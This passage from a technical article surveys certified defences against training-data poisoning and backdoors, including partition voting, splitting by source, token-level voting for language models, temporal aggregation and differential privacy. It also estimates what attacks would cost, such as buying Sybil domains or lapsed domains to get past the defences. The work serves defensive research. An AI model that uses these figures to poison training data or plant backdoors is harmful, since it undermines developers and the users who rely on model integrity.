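A per-source cap doesn't prove that the model will answer as it would have without the poisoned documents. A developer who limits an attacker to 90 documents is relying on experiments in which 100 failed, but an attack that teaches the model some other behaviour might need fewer. A few defences do come with a proof, called a certificate, that up to a stated number of changes to the training data cannot alter the model's answer to a particular input.

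### A vote among separate models

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a simple defence of this kind for classifiers, which are models that choose one answer from a fixed list. The developer uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of *k* parts. The hash depends only on that example, so adding a poisoned example can't move any other example to a different part. The developer then trains one model on each part. The models vote on each input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

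Each poisoned example lands in one part and can corrupt only one model. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "safe" over "unsafe". In the worst case, each corrupted model switches from "safe" to "unsafe", which reduces the lead of 40 by two, so 20 poisoned examples bring the vote to 50–50. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the answer that comes first in the list. The result therefore survives 20 poisoned examples if "safe" comes first, and 19 if "unsafe" does. With *a* votes for the winner and *b* for the runner-up, the certificate is

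$$\left\lfloor \frac{a-b-t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up comes earlier in the list and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one version and adds another, possibly in a different part.

The developer can calculate this number without clean data. With a 70–30 vote, removing any 19 examples would leave the answer the same, so if the attacker added no more than 19, the clean data would have given that answer too.

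Levine and Feizi split MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, into 1,200 parts of about 50 images each. The vote was 95.85% accurate, and for half the test images it was both correct and certified against 448 changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs that are much harder to classify, 50 parts gave 70.16% accuracy and a corresponding certificate of nine changes. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the certificate to five, because each model was trained on only about 200 photographs. A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so the developer wants many parts, but each part has to be large enough to train a useful model.

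### Splitting the data by source

Levine and Feizi's method counts examples, so 21 documents from one website could in principle overturn a 70–30 vote. The developer could instead hash each source's name, such as its domain, to put all its documents in the same part. A source could then corrupt only one model, and the same proof would show that the vote tolerates about 20 poisoned sources, however many documents each supplies. Nobody appears to have tested this extension of the published method on a web corpus.

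Researchers have done something similar in federated learning, in which many phones or other clients help train a model without handing over their data. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) gives guarantees that hold whatever a limited number of malicious clients do to their data. *FLCert* (2022) describes a version that groups clients by a hash of their user ID, trains one model per group and takes a majority vote. Clients can't change their IDs after registering, so they can't move to another group. *CARVY-FL* (2026), which covers the same kind of voting, also states its guarantee as a number of malicious clients.

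A guarantee counted in sources is still open to Sybil attacks. If the attacker knows the hash function, they can choose 21 domain names that fall in 21 different parts, for about $210. If the hash is secret, they would need about 35 domains on average, because some would fall in the same part and others would fall in parts whose models already vote for the attacker's answer.

A cap would make the attack harder than it is in the proof, which assumes that a single poisoned document can take over a model. The gibberish backdoor needed more than 100. If each of the 100 models needed 250, the attacker would have to place 5,250 documents to corrupt 21 of them. Under a lifetime cap of 20 documents per domain, the attacker would need 13 domains in each of 21 parts, or 273 in total, compared with 13 for a single model. The figure of 273 isn't a guarantee, because it depends on the measured threshold.

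Splitting by source also suppresses knowledge that few sources have, because a guarantee that 20 poisoned sources can't change an answer applies equally to 20 honest ones. A fact found only on Wikipedia would reach one model in 100, and the other 99 could outvote it. Large sources also make the parts uneven. In the German academic corpus, one host supplied 9.3% of the web-page tokens, so its part would be at least nine times the average size unless the developer capped that host.

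### What the vote costs

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested Levine and Feizi's method on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 categories. A single model was right 52.5% of the time, but accuracy fell to 35.9% when the data was split into three parts and to 18.3% with sixteen. They suggest estimating how many parts a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy.

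Training the sixteen models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model, because each of the sixteen was smaller. Classifying the 50,000 test images took longer, 119 seconds instead of 15.

Two refinements give larger certificates. Finite Aggregation lets the models' training sets overlap in a structured way, and Run-off Election adds a second round of voting.

In practice, the vote resisted far more poison than the certificates guarantee. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by adding one black pixel to some training images and giving them the wrong label. With 3,843 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 81% of the time on a single model but only 2% on a vote of sixteen models, whose certificate cannot exceed eight. The next table, calculated from their results, shows the average number of poisoned images per model.

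| Models voting | Poisoned images per model | Poison share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 427 | 0.1% | 15% |
| 9 | 427 | 0.3% | 17% |
| 1 | 1,281 | 0.1% | 67% |
| 3 | 1,281 | 0.3% | 75% |

Splitting the data among three models cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 15% when the share of poisoned images stayed at 0.1%. When the number of poisoned images stayed at 427 per model, tripling their share hardly changed the success rate. The number of poisoned images therefore mattered more than their share here too, and splitting the data helps because it leaves fewer of them for each model. But the number didn't fully determine the success rate. With a larger and more visible patch, 32 poisoned images per model gave a success rate of 70% for one model trained on all the data, but 92% for four models trained on a quarter each.

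*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) addresses part of the gap between what is proved and what happens in practice. It uses the trained models' internal details to measure the most damage an attacker could do by changing labels.

### Voting on text

Voting works when there are few possible answers, but if 100 language models each write a paragraph, probably no two will match. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) instead let the models vote on each token. The winning token is added to the text, and all the models continue from there. Changing an early token changes the context for every later one, so the certificate for a passage is only as strong as the weakest certificate among its tokens.

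Many changes to a text are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that an attacker can't change any token, and validity means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful token or phrase. Suppose 12 of 20 models vote for "wash", eight for "clean" and none for "burn". An attacker who corrupts three models can make "clean" win outright. The attacker needs to corrupt eight to make "burn" win, because "burn" has to overtake both other words.

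Their largest test used an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small open model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a different valid tool call. The maximum possible was 250, so nearly all the models agreed on that request. They chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning.

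If each part held one contractor's work, the same vote would tolerate more than 200 hostile contractors, but the developer would have to hire 500 contractors in total. Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware.

The guarantees were weaker for conversation. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and tested three small models. The ordinary vote guaranteed that about the first six tokens of a reply would stay the same against one poisoned example, but less than one token against nine. Ruling out a specific unsafe reply was easier, with guarantees of 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and eight or nine against nine. The vote did better against an actual attack that poisoned 10%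 of the data, reducing the attack's highest success rate from 49% for a single model to below 6%.

These certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model could win every vote. Ghitu and Wicker also leave triggered backdoors as an open problem. A certificate for an ordinary prompt doesn't apply to the same prompt with a trigger added.

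Protecting pretraining in the same way would mean pretraining every model separately. If a developer split the Olmo 3 mix into 100 parts, each model would train on about 59 billion tokens. The scaling law used earlier to estimate the effect of a cap predicts that each model's perplexity would be about a third higher. Voting might recover some of the lost quality, but every answer would require running all 100 models.

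### Counting how long an attack lasts

An attacker can buy more domains but can't publish anything in the past. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, built a defence on this. They give every training example a birth date, the time it became available for collection. They then measure an attack by its earliness, the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and its duration, the time from the first poisoned example to the last. If an attacker posts from March through May and the developer collects data through December, the attack has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three.

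The defence assumes that attackers can't set the birth dates. A website owner can print any date on a page, so a developer would have to use a record that the owner can't edit, such as the first crawl that contains the page. Similarly, if the developer dates each image in a list by the list's release, someone who buys a lapsed domain can replace its images, and the replacements will look as old as the list.

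In Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, the developer trains a new model each month on the latest *n* months of data and takes a vote of the latest *k* models. Suppose *n* is 1 and *k* is 24. An attack that began within the last six months can affect only the six newest models. If the other 18 favour one answer over another by 13 to 5, that answer still wins by 13 to 11 even if all six affected models vote against it. This holds however many documents and domains the attacker poisoned. A larger *n* weakens the guarantee because each month's poisoned data then reaches *n* models, so an attack lasting *d* months can affect up to *d* + *n* − 1 models.

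Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published from 2012 to 2017. The models sorted each month's headlines into 41 categories after training only on earlier months. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. With 24 models, each trained on one month, accuracy was only slightly lower, and a sizable share of the answers provably survived attacks that had begun as much as 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. All the models used the same pretrained language model to process the headlines, and the guarantee doesn't cover poison in that model.

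Under a per-source cap, the attacker gets a new allowance in each time window. Temporal aggregation doesn't limit the number of documents, but it gives the attacker few votes if the attack is short. The table compares the two, using a cap of 20 documents per source each month.

| Attack | Poisoned documents the cap admits | Votes the attack can change, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 domains for one month | Up to 20,000 | 1 |
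| One domain for 24 months | Up to 480 | 24 |

The two methods would work well together. The patient attacker with one domain could affect all 24 models, but the cap would limit each model to 20 poisoned documents, far fewer than the gibberish backdoor needed.

The main difficulty for a language model is that there is too little new text. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl contained about 0.7 billion new addresses. If one in 80 survived filtering, as in the Olmo 3 pipeline, the remaining pages would supply roughly 16 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 800 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

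### How much poison any defence could tolerate

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that applies to every defence. Suppose a dataset has *N* examples, and the best possible learning method needs at least *n* clean examples to answer a given question reliably. The conjecture is that no method can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. At that level one example in every *n* is poisoned, so a method that has to learn from at least *n* examples will, on average, include at least one that is poisoned.

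The paper proves the conjecture for several simplified problems. In one, the dataset contains *m* unrelated facts, each repeated equally often. A method can learn a fact only by seeing it, so *n* is roughly *m*. Each fact appears about *N*/*m* times, and an attacker who replaces every copy of one fact leaves no evidence for the right answer.

If the conjecture is true, Levine and Feizi's vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The developer can divide the data into *N*/*n* parts, each just large enough to train a reliable model. The number of poisoned examples the vote tolerates then grows with *N*/*n*, so a method that learns from fewer examples allows more parts and a higher tolerance. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by training on randomly altered copies of each image, which helped the models learn more from the same data. At similar accuracy, the certified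 tolerance roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a set of traffic signs.

This limit rises with the size of the dataset, whereas the threshold of about 250 documents did not. Both results can be true because the conjecture gives a maximum for the best possible defence, while Souly and colleagues measured ordinary training, in which one model learns from every document and protection can fall far short of that maximum.

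Suppose a model needs 10 million documents and the corpus has 3.15 billion, as in the Olmo 3 mix. A developer could then train 315 models on separate parts of the corpus and take a majority vote. If all the models agreed before the attack, an attacker would have to corrupt 158 of them to change the result, which would take about 39,500 poisoned documents at 250 per model. Doubling the corpus would allow twice as many models and require about twice as many poisoned documents, so adding clean data would help again.

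Obscure facts remain vulnerable. If one document in 100 million mentions a fact, the same corpus contains about 30 honest mentions, and a similar number of false ones could leave any method unable to tell which are true. The conjecture assumes that the defence uses only the examples. A developer who also knows where each document came from, and has good reason to trust some sources more than others, might do better.

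### Limits on users in differential privacy

Developers already limit individual contributions for a different purpose, which is privacy. A training procedure *A* is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any outcome. For any two datasets *S* and *S′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set *U* of outcomes,

$$\Pr(A(S)\in U) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(A(S')\in U).$$

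A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. To achieve it, the developer adds enough random noise to hide the largest effect one person could have, so allowing each person 10,000 examples requires much more noise than allowing ten. *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) analysed a common remedy, keeping each user's first *τ* examples and discarding the rest. This limit is a close precedent for a lifetime cap per source.

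A low limit discards data and under-represents heavy users, while a high one requires more noise. Amin and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a developer who publishes the sum of all users' contributions, counting at most *T* from each. If user *i* contributes *x*ᵢ, the expected error is at most

$$\frac{T}{\varepsilon} + \sum_i \max(0,\,x_i-T).$$

The first term is the noise, and the second is the amount cut off. Raising *T* by one adds 1/*ε* to the first term and subtracts one from the second for each user still above the limit. The best limit therefore leaves about 1/*ε* users above it, or ten when *ε* is 0.1.

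The researchers tried several limits on a dataset of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. A limit set at a fixed percentile of users, such as the median, could work well at one privacy level and poorly at others. For machine learning in general, they found that no limit removes both kinds of error, even with unlimited data.

*Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) replaces a hard limit with weights that gradually reduce the influence of heavy users. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) reports a way of limiting contributions that gives a lower average error than Amin and colleagues' method when estimating a mean.

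Differential privacy can also provide a guarantee against poisoning. If the definition treats each source as a person, applying the inequality once per source shows that *s* poisoned sources can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^(*sε*). When *ε* is 0.1, the factor for 13 sources is at most 3.7, so an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance on clean data would stay below four in a million. When *ε* is 1, the factor is about 440,000, and the guarantee is almost useless. Small values of *ε* are hard to achieve because of the noise they require. Amin and colleagues point out that the US Census Bureau had to settle for much weaker privacy than the method's inventors had envisaged to keep its statistics useful.
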